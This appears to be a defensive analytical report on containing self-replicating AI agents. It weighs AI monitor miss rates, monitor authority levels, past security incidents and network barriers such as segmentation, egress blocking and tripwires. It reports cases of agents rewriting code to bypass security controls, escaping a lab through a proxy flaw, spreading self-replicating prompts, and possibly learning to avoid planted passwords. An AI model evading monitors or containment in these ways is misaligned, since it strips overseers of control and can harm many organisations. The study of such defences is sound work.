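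According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), *N* independent versions of a program used to cost about *N* times as much as one. Extra AI monitors are cheap by comparison. At the prices Canale reports, running another model over the large provider's 10,099 alerts would cost between $8 and $91. Analysts' time costs more. If either monitor can send them an alert and the monitors' false alarms rarely coincide, analysts would receive about 200 false alerts instead of 100, which adds 50 hours of reading. Anand and colleagues suggest combining models to reduce false alarms, but if analysts saw only the alerts that both monitors raised, the pair with a correlation of 0.5 would miss 7.4 per cent of copies, more than either monitor alone.

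Different detection methods can fail together if they depend on the same records. For example, neither an AI monitor nor a set of rules can detect an agent on a server that sends no telemetry.

### Planting test cases

Defenders can put harmless imitations of an agent's activity on their own network and see which monitors flag them. Because they know what they planted, they can count the misses and measure how often two monitors miss the same case, rather than assuming that their misses are independent. Frequent tests also expose a compromised or unavailable monitor, since the expected alert never arrives. OpenAI is adding automated probes to its research systems to check regularly that its controls work.

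Small tests can't establish a very low miss rate. If two monitors never miss the same case in 100 tests, they could still both miss about 3 per cent of cases. To be 95 per cent confident that the joint miss rate is below 0.25 per cent, defenders would need about 1,200 tests without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli made a similar argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* about software whose failure could kill people. The failure rates required of such software are so low that no feasible test could show that separate versions fail independently.

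Software can check whether each planted case triggered an alert, so most of the work is designing realistic cases that can't spread. The greater weakness is that people can plant only behaviour they have thought of. Monitors probably do best on that behaviour, so the measured miss rate is little help in estimating how often they would miss an agent that does something new.

### Reading discarded alerts

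Analysts can also read a random sample of the alerts that an AI monitor discarded. They will find few of the true alerts this way, but over time they can estimate the monitor's miss rate. If the large cloud provider had the same number of alerts every day and its analysts read 200 discarded ones a day, they would find about three true alerts in a month. They could then roughly estimate the miss rate, but the reading would take 3,000 hours.

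Analysts can save time by reading only the alerts on which two monitors disagree, which include every copy that one monitor recognised and the other missed. This method can't find copies that both monitors failed to recognise, because, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes, an error all the judges share produces no disagreement. Reading a random sample of alerts can find those copies, provided the analysts recognise what the monitors didn't. Neither method finds copies that raised no alert.

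## How much automated tools should be allowed to decide and do

An AI monitor with more authority can stop a real agent sooner, but its errors do more damage. If the monitor can only send alerts, a false alarm takes up perhaps half an hour of an analyst's time. If it can also disconnect servers, the same mistake could take a shop or a hospital offline.

### Four levels of authority

A tool can report what it finds, recommend an action, act unless a person objects, or act alone. Suppose a cloud provider's AI monitor concludes that each of an online shop's 20 rented servers is running a copy of a replicating agent. The obvious response is to isolate the servers by blocking all their traffic, but that would also take the shop offline.

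If the monitor can only report, its alert joins a queue, and an analyst might deal with it 12 hours later. If it can also recommend isolating the servers, it pages the on-call analyst with its evidence, and the analyst approves or rejects the isolation within an hour. At the next level, the monitor warns the analyst that it will isolate the servers in 15 minutes unless somebody objects. A monitor that acts alone isolates them within seconds, and people review the decision afterwards.

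| Level | Wait | Extra copies, if they double every three days | Extra copies, if they double every two hours | If the monitor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 12 hours | 2.4 | 1,260 | The analyst probably notices, and the shop stays online |
| Recommend | 1 hour | 0.2 | 8 | The analyst probably notices, and the shop stays online |
| Act unless a person objects | 15 minutes | 0.05 | 2 | The shop goes offline unless someone objects in time |
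| Act alone | Seconds | 0 | 0 | The shop goes offline until someone reverses it |

Paging an analyst prevents about 1,250 copies of the faster agent, and letting the monitor act alone prevents only eight more. For the slower agent, what the monitor is allowed to do makes little difference once an analyst is on the way.

At the third level, an agent that controls the shop's servers may also control its email, and could object in the shop's name. The provider would have to phone the shop to confirm any objection, which is hard to do in 15 minutes at night.

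### Comparing the cost of delay with the cost of error

Let *p* be the probability that the alert is correct, *D* the cost of the extra copies that appear while the provider waits for a person, and *E* the cost of isolating an innocent customer. Isolating at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*. Waiting for an analyst who then decides correctly has an expected cost of *pD*. Isolating at once is better when

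*p* > *E* / (*D* + *E*).

Suppose a wrongful isolation costs the shop $20,000 in lost sales, and each extra copy costs $2,000 to find and remove. The table gives the lowest probability at which the monitor should isolate the servers without waiting.

| | An analyst can decide in 1 hour | Nobody will look for 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Copies double every three days | 98% | 80% |
| Copies double every two hours | 55% | 0.8% |

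In the earlier example of a large provider, about half of the alerts were true after triage. A monitor that accurate should leave the decision to an analyst if one is on call, even against the fast agent. If nobody will look until morning, the monitor should isolate the servers when the agent is fast and wait when it is slow. How much authority tools should have therefore depends on whether an analyst is available as well as on how accurate the monitor is, so a provider that pays for a night shift can give its tools less authority.

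The provider will rarely know the doubling time when the first alert arrives, and the monitor's estimate of *p* may be badly wrong for unfamiliar behaviour. Lost sales are also a poor measure of the harm when a hospital loses access to its patient records for an afternoon. For customers like hospitals, the provider should probably require a person's approval at any hour and pay to have that person available.

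The formula also treats each error as a separate event, but in 2010 and again in 2024, a single error by a security company affected a great many machines at once.

### Two faulty updates

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update that wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a file Windows needs, as a virus. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that the program tried to destroy or quarantine the file, which sent computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3 into an endless cycle of restarts. McAfee later told customers that it had not tested that version of Windows with version 8.7 of its own software, according to Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*.

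McAfee withdrew the update for corporate customers within about five hours. By then, about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island had stopped treating emergency patients without traumas (CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*), and state police in Kentucky had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. McAfee estimated that the update had affected less than half of 1 per cent of its corporate accounts. That may be an underestimate, because the head of a company helping with the repairs said that one multinational alone had 50,000 affected PCs (InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup*).

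Many companies distributed McAfee's updates through a central management tool. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) explains that this tool seemed to have spread the faulty update faster but could not undo it, because the affected machines had lost their network connections. Technicians had to go to most of these machines in person. At 15 minutes each, 100 technicians would need about 16 working days to repair 50,000 machines.

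CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 did more damage in less time than Code Red. The company released it at 04:09 UTC (CrowdStrike, 2024) and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its incident report (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). In those 78 minutes the update reached 8.5 million Windows devices, about 24 times as many machines as Code Red infected in 14 hours. That was still under 1 per cent of all Windows devices, according to the Microsoft count reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024).

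CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new detection rule that needed 21 values when the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests and rules had accepted anything in the 21st place, so nobody had noticed that the value was missing. About 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

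The McAfee and CrowdStrike cases don't show how often an AI monitor would isolate the wrong machine, because neither involved an AI misjudging anything. McAfee sent out a bad signature. CrowdStrike describes the content it updated as separate from its AI detection, and the crash had nothing to do with how well the rule found attacks.

A trusted tool with deep access can be wrong everywhere at the same moment. A cloud provider might use one AI monitor for all its customers and update it for all of them at once. If the new version mistook a popular office assistant for a replicating agent, it could isolate 10,000 customers in a few minutes. At $20,000 each, that would cost $200 million, and probably more, because the provider's staff might need two hours to restore one customer and could not restore 10,000 in that time. An attacker could also try to trigger these isolations by planting the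 agent's recognisable files on innocent machines.

CrowdStrike's main remedy also suits AI monitors. The company now releases updates to a small group of machines first, watches for crashes or a jump in false alarms, and only then widens the release. It also lets customers choose when to install them. During a four-hour test, an agent that doubles every three days grows by 4 per cent, while one that doubles every two hours grows fourfold.

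A provider could also limit how many servers the monitor may isolate in an hour without a person's approval. With a limit of 20, the monitor could hold back the two-hour agent only while there were fewer than about 58 copies, because above that number the agent would add more than 20 copies an hour. When the monitor reaches the limit, it should therefore page someone with the authority to raise it.

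### The worm that removed another worm

In August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm appeared, somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows machines through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that the traffic could bring down a company's network when many of its machines downloaded the patch at once. Welchia also got into Air Canada's network, according to OODA Loop.

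Welchia's best-documented damage was to the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003) reports that the worm struck at 3:05 on a Monday afternoon and slowed web access on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill. The Navy had contained it by Wednesday morning but was still cleaning up. The worm researcher Nicholas Weaver (2003) wrote on a security mailing list that week that the Navy's trouble should have been the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

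Welchia did roughly what its author seems to have intended on each machine, but it caused harm by doing so on thousands of machines at once. Its author also had no permission to access those machines and no way to recall the copies. Using a friendly replicating agent to stop a hostile one would raise the same problems.

The Navy's caution also left its network open to the Welchia worm. Microsoft's patch had been available for a month, but the Navy was still testing it because earlier patches had caused trouble. "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you," Captain Chris Christopher said of this caution in Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). He wished the Navy had installed the patch two days earlier. Under a rule to cut testing short as soon as any worm used the flaw, the Navy would have started installing the patch when Blaster appeared, about a week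 before Welchia.

Isolation itself did harm at the US State Department. When the department quarantined a network because of the Welchia worm, it cut off the system that checks visa applicants against some 15 million records of criminals and suspected terrorists. IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* reports that checks abroad stopped from noon until 9 p.m., although a spokeswoman denied that the worm had infected that system.

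### OpenAI's plan

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set out when its staff must stop an experiment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes monitors that check a model's written reasoning and its actions. They are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

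The important change is that responders must show that a severe alert is false before they let a run continue. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders judged that they didn't need to stop the test run. They could not have met the new requirement, because the alert was not false. This assumes that the monitor would have rated the alert as severe, which is the step that failed at Hugging Face.

If notification and review each take the full half hour, an agent that doubles every two hours grows by 41 per cent before anyone pauses it. OpenAI is also building a system to end an evaluation when nobody responds to the alert. This is the third level of authority, because no reply counts as approval. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal.

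OpenAI's coding tool Codex already lets a model block individual actions. An optional second model reviews commands that need special permissions, and either asks the user or blocks the risky ones. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the incident runs tested. Wrongly blocking one command usually does little harm, so it is sensible to let a tool do this without human approval.

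The same reasoning makes OpenAI's plan easier to adopt for its own tests than for any provider's customers. If a false alarm interrupts a test, the test can resume the next day with some computing time lost, but a shop that loses its AI service can't recover the sales it misses while the provider investigates.

### Who may act on whose machines

OpenAI can stop its own experiments without asking anybody. But most replicating agents would run on machines that belong to someone else, so stopping them raises the question of legal authority.

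Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that much has been written about preventing AI systems from operating outside human control, but very little about what to do once one has begun to. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to address this, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

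A threshold would have to be quick to check. For a replicating agent, it might be that three unrelated organisations have found copies and that the number of copies is still rising a day after they started removing them. Without such a threshold, officials would be arguing about whether the situation was an emergency while the agent spread.

The table sets out who could act today and on what basis.

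| Who | What they can do | Evidence they would use | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Pause its own tests; cancel a customer's key | Its monitors and account records | Ownership; its terms of service |
| Cloud provider | Isolate or suspend a customer | Abuse complaints, traffic, malware scans | Its contract with the customer |
| Organisation under attack | Disconnect its machines and replace passwords | Its own telemetry | Ownership |
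| Police | Seize servers, as with Emotet | An investigation that can satisfy a court | Criminal law, country by country |
| Government in an emergency | Order others to disconnect | No agreed threshold | Unclear in many countries |

California's Senate Bill 53 and rules under the EU's AI Act both cover loss of control, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025). But a law that requires a company to plan for a risk doesn't necessarily let anyone disconnect a third party's machines. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not even cover the model that did most of the work in the July breach, which OpenAI used only internally.

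In the United States, the think tank CNAS (2025) concluded that the government's AI Action Plan leaves open questions about who has authority to do what. RAND runs exercises in which participants act as the National Security Council's senior members, meeting during an AI crisis to recommend a response. Such exercises are one inexpensive way to find these gaps. China has issued more specific guidance through its technical committee TC260, which published an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Because the guide is for companies that offer AI services, it would help most with agents that run on hosted models.

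International agreement would take longest. Chatham House suggests relying on institutions that can use their own crisis procedures without waiting for states to reach a consensus. Its example is the Financial Stability Board, whose arrangements for financial crises could extend to shocks caused by AI. The nearest equivalent for replicating agents may be a working relationship like the one the Conficker group built with ICANN.

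### A model of one's own

Hugging Face's advice to keep a vetted model on one's own machines is more about investigating than acting. In July, its model only analysed the evidence, which is the first level of authority, or at most the second.

Vetting the model is the hard part. The training organisation SANS, in a summary of a debriefing for security leaders, notes that Hugging Face's team had not yet checked its own model for hidden behaviour. A model that has been tampered with can do harm even if it only reports. For example, it could leave one stolen key off a list of several hundred.

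SANS thinks most organisations should not buy graphics processors for this purpose. It recommends renting capacity from a provider that has agreed in advance to accept such work, and using software that can switch between models. Arranging this takes weeks, so a team needs to do it before an outbreak. It would cost less than Hugging Face's arrangement, but evidence would still leave the organisation. SANS sells security training, but the spending it recommends here would go to other companies.

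### Reviewers who approve everything

The calculations above assume that the analyst decides correctly. People who work with a tool that is usually right tend to accept its suggestions without checking and to overlook problems it doesn't flag. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it mainly in fields such as aviation and medicine. It is less clear how strongly it affects security analysts.

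Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the alert of 27 June among several warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. People gave a tool's correct alert too little weight, so the July intrusion is not an example of automation bias. Axelsson expected operators to respond this way when their alarms are often wrong. Better tools would reduce that problem but make automation bias more likely.

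Analysts sometimes have good reason to stop checking a tool's decisions. If the tool is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes half an hour, an analyst works 50 hours to catch one error. At $100 an hour that is $5,000, well below the $20,000 that a wrongful isolation costs the shop, so checking is worthwhile. If the tool is right 999 times in 1,000, catching one error costs $50,000, and the provider would do better to let the tool act and compensate the shop when it is wrong. Checking every case would still make sense for hospitals.

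The worst arrangement is a reviewer who approves everything while others believe the decisions are being checked. With the 194 alerts in the provider example, this reviewer would isolate the same 100 innocent customers as a tool acting alone, only later. A provider can test for this by inserting a few recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers approve. It can also have analysts record their own verdicts on a sample of cases before they see the tool's.

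Loss of skill takes longer to show. Suppose ten analysts together decide on 500 isolations a year, and a tool then starts handling 98 per cent of them. Each analyst now makes one decision a year, probably a difficult one. These analysts would have to take over if the tool failed or an agent compromised it.

The McAfee update shows why that matters. Peter Juvinall, a systems administrator at Illinois State University, told CBS News that he first thought the restarting computers had a virus. His colleagues traced the problem to the antivirus update, stopped further downloads and began repairing machines by hand. A team that only knew how to follow the antivirus program's instructions might have kept installing the update. Realistic exercises can preserve some of this skill. SANS asks teams when they last replaced every password and key for real rather than on paper, and whether they have rehearsed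 two serious incidents in the same week.

### Approving the rule instead of each case

People cannot approve each case quickly enough to contain the fastest agents, but they can approve a rule in advance and let the tool apply it.

The provider and the shop could agree on such a rule when the shop signs up. If the AI monitor flags a server and a separate signal, such as a complaint from another network, supports the flag, the provider may stop the shop's servers from opening connections to new destinations. Customers can still reach the shop, and the shop can still reach its payment company. The agent can't attack new outside targets from those servers, though it might still spread among the shop's own machines or send messages through a destination that remains open.

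Because this measure is milder, the monitor can use it on less certain alerts. Suppose a wrongful block costs the shop $1,000 instead of $20,000, and an analyst can decide within an hour. The monitor should then act at once against the two-hour agent if the alert is at least 6 per cent likely to be true, compared with 55 per cent for full isolation. For the three-day agent the threshold is still 72 per cent, so the monitor can usually wait for the analyst.

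A tool can reverse an action only if it can still reach the machine. McAfee's customers lost that access when their machines lost their network connections. A provider that isolates a server should therefore keep one management channel open and save a copy of the disk before anyone wipes it, which also preserves evidence. It makes sense to let a tool block traffic by itself but require a person's approval to delete data, since a deletion can't be undone without a copy.

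Time limits are harder to get right, because someone has to decide what happens if the limit expires before anyone has looked. If the block ends automatically after an hour, an innocent shop loses little, but a real agent only has to wait. If the block stays until a person lifts it, a false alarm on Friday evening could last until Monday. OpenAI chose to stop when nobody answers, which suits tests that can resume. For the shop, the provider could keep the mild block, page a second person, and move to full isolation only if the servers started attacking others again.

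## Measures that work without recognising the agent

Some defences don't rely on a monitor to classify programs correctly, which matters because a wrong classification can take a shop offline. A firewall rule that stops the payroll server from contacting the library's printers applies equally to a legitimate program and a replicating agent. Such measures slow an agent down or limit how many machines it can reach, so defenders can take longer to find each copy and miss more of them without losing control.

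### Dividing a network into segments

In a flat network, every machine can connect to every other. Segmentation divides the network into groups and allows only those connections between groups that somebody has listed as necessary. Guan and colleagues released their agent on a flat network, which they describe as a worst case.

Suppose segmentation cuts the number of vulnerable machines each copy can reach to a quarter. If the speed of spread is proportional to that number, an agent that doubled every three days now doubles every 12, and the longest mean removal time that still stops it rises from 4.3 days to about 17. The last column of the table assumes that monitors never find 10 per cent of copies and that defenders remove the others at once.

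| Share of vulnerable machines still reachable | Doubling time without removals | Spread stops if mean removal time is below | Hidden copies after a year, starting from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 days | 4.3 days | 4,600 |
| Half | 6 days | 8.7 days | 68 |
| A quarter | 12 days | 17 days | 8 |
| A tenth | 30 days | 43 days | 2 |

Cutting the agent's reach to a quarter of its original level helps against hidden copies as much as reducing the monitors' blind spot from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

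The assumption of proportional spread fits an AI agent less well than a worm like Code Red, which probed addresses at random and would have needed four times as many probes to find each victim. The speed of Guan and colleagues' agent depended mainly on the hundreds of model calls it made for each target, and having fewer targets doesn't change how long that work takes. For such an agent, segmentation mostly limits the total number of machines each copy can take over, and may not slow the first few takeovers.

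Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, calculated the effect of segmentation on two real networks. At a university with 300 machines, segmentation cut the number of permitted connections from 90,000 to 4,045, so each machine could contact about 13 others on average. If all 13 were vulnerable, an agent that needed 4.3 days per copy would run out of targets after eight weeks. But if only one machine in 20 were vulnerable, each copy would find an average of 0.67 machines to infect, and the outbreak would die out after about three machines, even if nobody removed any copies. Without segmentation, the same agent could have reached all 15 vulnerable machines.

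A few servers, such as those that handle logins and backups, were dangerous exceptions to that average because they still had to connect to nearly everything. An intruder could therefore still reach almost any machine by moving through several others in turn. The number of pairs of machines with some route between them fell by only 5.6 per cent at the university and 27.3 per cent at the second organisation, a care provider. Segmentation also left every software flaw in place. Basta and colleagues estimated that it cut the risk of an attacker taking over a given machine by about 20 per cent on average. These less flattering results are more convincing because one of the researchers works for a company that sells segmentation.

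The placement of barriers matters as much as their number. Suppose each infected laptop infects an average of 0.7 other laptops and 0.4 servers, and each infected server infects an average of 0.7 other servers and 0.4 laptops. Each copy then produces an average of 1.1 others, and the agent spreads. Blocking traffic between laptops and servers reduces this figure to 0.7, and the agent dies out in both groups. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a similar invented example, in which isolation and controls on persistence reduce the figure from 1.092 to 0.381.

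Segmentation could also cut an agent off from its model. On Guan and colleagues' network, only five of the 33 machines were meant to have the graphics processors that copies on weaker machines relied on for their reasoning. If a firewall let only a few approved machines connect to those five, copies on the remaining machines could not reason unless they could reach a model outside the network.

### Blocking outgoing connections by default

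Most company firewalls restrict incoming traffic but let machines inside contact almost any outside address. Blocking outgoing traffic by default limits each server to an approved list of destinations. A captured server could then not attack outside machines or download a model, and an agent that relies on a hosted model could not reach its provider, unless the addresses were on the list.

Guan and colleagues used this method to keep their agent inside the laboratory. They enforced the rules from outside the virtual machines, because the agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on a machine it had taken. When the agent tried to download software, a local server supplied saved copies. A further layer blocked outgoing traffic from the laboratory's own servers, including the one that supplied the copies.

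The last layer matters because OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a flaw in this kind of server. Any barrier with a permitted route through it depends on the software handling that route, so a second barrier behind it is worth having. Configuration mistakes can also defeat a barrier, as Anthropic found when its supposedly closed tests had internet access.

A company can also limit how much data leaves instead of where it goes. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced such limits around the systems that hold its model weights, so that a thief would need a long time to move such large files. The same limits could slow an agent that carries its own model weights. At one megabit per second, a compact 4.5-gigabyte model would take ten hours to leave a machine, and the 119-gigabyte model in Air and colleagues' tests would take 11 days. The limit would barely slow an agent that uses a hosted model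 and whose files total 50 kilobytes.

### Expiring passwords and prompt patches

Copies of Guan and colleagues' agent shared every password they found, so one copy could log in to a machine with a password that another had stolen elsewhere. Every copy can use a stolen password for as long as it works, which could be a year. If a key expires after an hour, a copy that steals it at a random moment has an average of 30 minutes to use it, and most of the keys in the shared collection are soon useless.

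Short key lifetimes help less while the agent still controls the machine, because it can steal each new key as it arrives. They also do little against a program that uses a key within seconds, as a worm like Shai-Hulud can. Narrow permissions partly make up for this, because a stolen key gives the agent less access if it can publish only one package or works only from one machine. Expiry probably helps most after a clean-up, when an overlooked key would otherwise let the agent back in.

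Installing patches quickly reduces the number of flaws an agent can use. Suppose two serious flaws a month become public in software that a company runs. If the company takes 30 days to install each patch, it has an average of two known, unpatched flaws at any time. If it takes three days, the average is 0.2, and for most of the month there are none. Speed matters more against an AI agent than against older worms. Guan and colleagues expect that such an agent could start using a new flaw within hours of its publication, whereas WannaCry appeared months after the patch that would have stopped it.

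Patches do not fix bad passwords or settings. The agent took over machines with documented software flaws in 52 per cent of attempts, averaged across machines, and did about as well (55 per cent) against more general weaknesses such as default passwords and exposed services. Installing patches quickly also leaves less time to test them. To allow time for testing, the Navy delayed the patch that would have stopped Welchia.

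### Limiting how fast a machine makes new contacts

Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed slowing worms without identifying them. An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one mostly reconnects to machines it has contacted recently. Limiting how fast a machine can connect to new ones should therefore slow a worm while hardly affecting normal use.

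*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle built at Hewlett-Packard. A machine could connect freely to the five addresses it had used most recently, plus about one new address per second. Other attempts waited in a queue, and once 100 were waiting, the throttle stopped all new connections. It halted the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got out. Because the throttle delayed unusual connections before it blocked any, a mistake usually held the user up for a second or so, and the researchers who tried it on their own computers reported no problems.

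The throttle protects other people's machines more than the one it runs on, so it needs wide adoption. Without the throttle, Nimda infected all 16 machines on a test network in just over 20 minutes. Installing it on half of them didn't slow the worm. With the throttle on three-quarters of the machines, Nimda infected only about half of the network in the same time, and with it on all of them, the worm could not spread.

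A limit of one new contact per second would hardly slow an AI agent. An agent with a three-day doubling time needs 4.3 days for each copy, and in that time it could contact about 370,000 machines without exceeding the limit. A useful limit would have to be far stricter, perhaps three new internal addresses a day. One copy would then need 11 days just to contact the other 32 machines on a network like Guan and colleagues'. A payroll server could work under that limit, but an administrator's laptop probably couldn't. The network equipment would also have to enforce the limit, because an agent with full control of a machine could switch off a limit enforced there.

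### Tripwires

A tripwire is something that no legitimate program has a reason to touch, such as a planted password for an account that nobody uses. Any attempt to log in with that password raises an alert. Unlike the measures above, a tripwire detects intruders, but it does so with a rule that fits in one line.

Suppose one copy in five tries a planted password before defenders find that copy by other means. If copies behave independently, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the first ten sets off the tripwire. The tripwire is therefore useful even though it misses 80 per cent of copies, which would be a terrible result for a monitor. If every machine holds a different planted password, investigators can also tell from the alert where the agent stole it, which gives them two infected machines to examine.

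Tripwires also produce few false alarms. If one in a million of the large provider's ten million workloads set off a tripwire harmlessly, perhaps because a backup program or a curious employee tried the password, the provider would get ten false alerts, compared with about 10,000 from its detector. Analysts could read all ten without AI triage.

Copies of one agent run the same model, so if that model learns to recognise planted passwords, all the copies may avoid them. Planted passwords would also not detect an agent that gets in through software flaws and never uses stolen passwords.

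### Why people leave the barriers down

These measures are old and mostly cheap to buy, but many organisations still don't use them. For example, OpenClaw's sandbox would have stopped Zhang and colleagues' self-replicating prompt, but it was off in all 50 real configurations they examined.

Of 36 saved configurations, 29 required a login to reach the agent, but a login does not block hostile text that arrives in an ordinary chat message. Restricting which commands an agent may run stopped the harmful commands, but infected agents still passed the text on in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 76 per cent without the restriction. An owner who saw no damage might reasonably think the attack had failed while the agent was still spreading it.

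Inconvenience and faulty software explain part of the neglect. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and switched to a weaker setting. Another found that permanently approving one harmless command had in effect approved every command. Zhang and colleagues recommend shipping the software with the sandbox on by default, so that users have to choose to turn it off.

Segmentation requires similar ongoing work. If 1 per cent of the university's 4,045 permitted connections changed each month, somebody would have to review about 40 requests a month, and each delay would stop a colleague from working. The easy response is to permit more connections than necessary, which gradually weakens the barrier without anyone intending it.

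Home devices are the largest gap, because nobody administers them. The owner of a cheap television box won't write a list of the addresses it may connect to. Manufacturers and internet providers could do more by default, as Deutsche Telekom did when it patched its customers' routers. But a box whose maker no longer supports it may never get another patch.

### Last resorts against a worldwide outbreak

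If an agent had already spread around the world and threatened lives on a large scale, a government might consider much cruder measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, assesses three, chosen because they could have global reach and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice.

The first measure is to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space. Vermeer doubts this would be viable. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside, while damage to power grids could cripple efforts to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

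A worldwide internet shutdown would be hard to carry out, because the internet has no central switch and many of the organisations that run it are outside American control. Traffic could take other routes, and a capable AI might find them sooner than people would. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control of essential infrastructure. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its eradication without the internet.

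A shutdown also seems poorly suited to containing either kind of replicating agent. It would cut a hosted-model agent off from its model, but the provider could do that by cancelling the agent's keys. Copies of a weight-carrying agent could keep spreading inside each company's own network. If a week offline let people remove half the copies, an agent that doubles every three days would make up the loss within three days of the internet's return.

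The third option is to release other AI tools, either to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to find and delete it. Vermeer considers these more likely to work, but they are speculative and could also escape control, a problem that Welchia illustrated on a small scale. A tool restricted enough to be safe might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, although it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever machines it could find.

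Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should put more effort into prevention and into planning with partners before a crisis. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as segmentation and cutting power to data centres, but calls them probably critical to an overall strategy. That seems right, since local measures can start while an outbreak is small and do far less harm if the alarm is false.

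### Whether barriers make AI monitors unnecessary

*Compositional Threat Analysis* argues that barriers like these can stop an agent even when defenders don't fully understand what triggers it or what it is trying to do. A sceptic could go further and say that a company with good barriers doesn't need AI monitors.

Barriers make simple detection work better. The university's segmented network permitted only 4.5 per cent of possible connections. A copy that tried three machines at random would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of being blocked at least once, and a fixed rule can report every blocked attempt. Some blocked attempts would come from badly configured devices such as printers, but a network of 300 machines should produce few enough for a person to check.

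The argument fails for copies that stay on permitted routes. If an agent watches which machines its host normally contacts and logs in to them with a stolen password that still works, it crosses no barrier and may not trigger a tripwire. To detect it, someone has to notice that the payroll server is doing something odd with a machine it is allowed to contact. An analyst might manage that on a small network, but a large cloud provider would need AI monitors, and it could not impose the university's rules on its customers. Somani and colleagues likewise call firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient against an AI outside human control.

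Governments would need to know the cause of an attack, not only that something had crossed a barrier. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, found that they needed to establish who or what was responsible to shape an international response. A firewall's log of blocked connections would rarely be enough to identify who or what that was.

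Barriers also don't reveal whether any copies remain. In May 2026 a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm hid instructions in the settings of programmers' editors and coding agents, so it ran again whenever someone opened an affected project. Replacing the AI model or clearing its conversation history would have left those instructions in place. *Compositional Threat Analysis* therefore recommends resetting every place where a copy could persist, including memory, plug-ins and start-up files.

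Rebuilding every machine from a clean image can remove copies of the agent without recognising them, but only from machines on the list. Suppose the university rebuilds 297 of its 300 machines and a copy survives on one of the three it missed. With a three-day doubling time and enough vulnerable machines, there would be 100 copies again after 20 days. If segmentation had stretched the doubling time to 12 days, reaching 100 copies would take 80 days, giving staff four times as long to notice the survivor.
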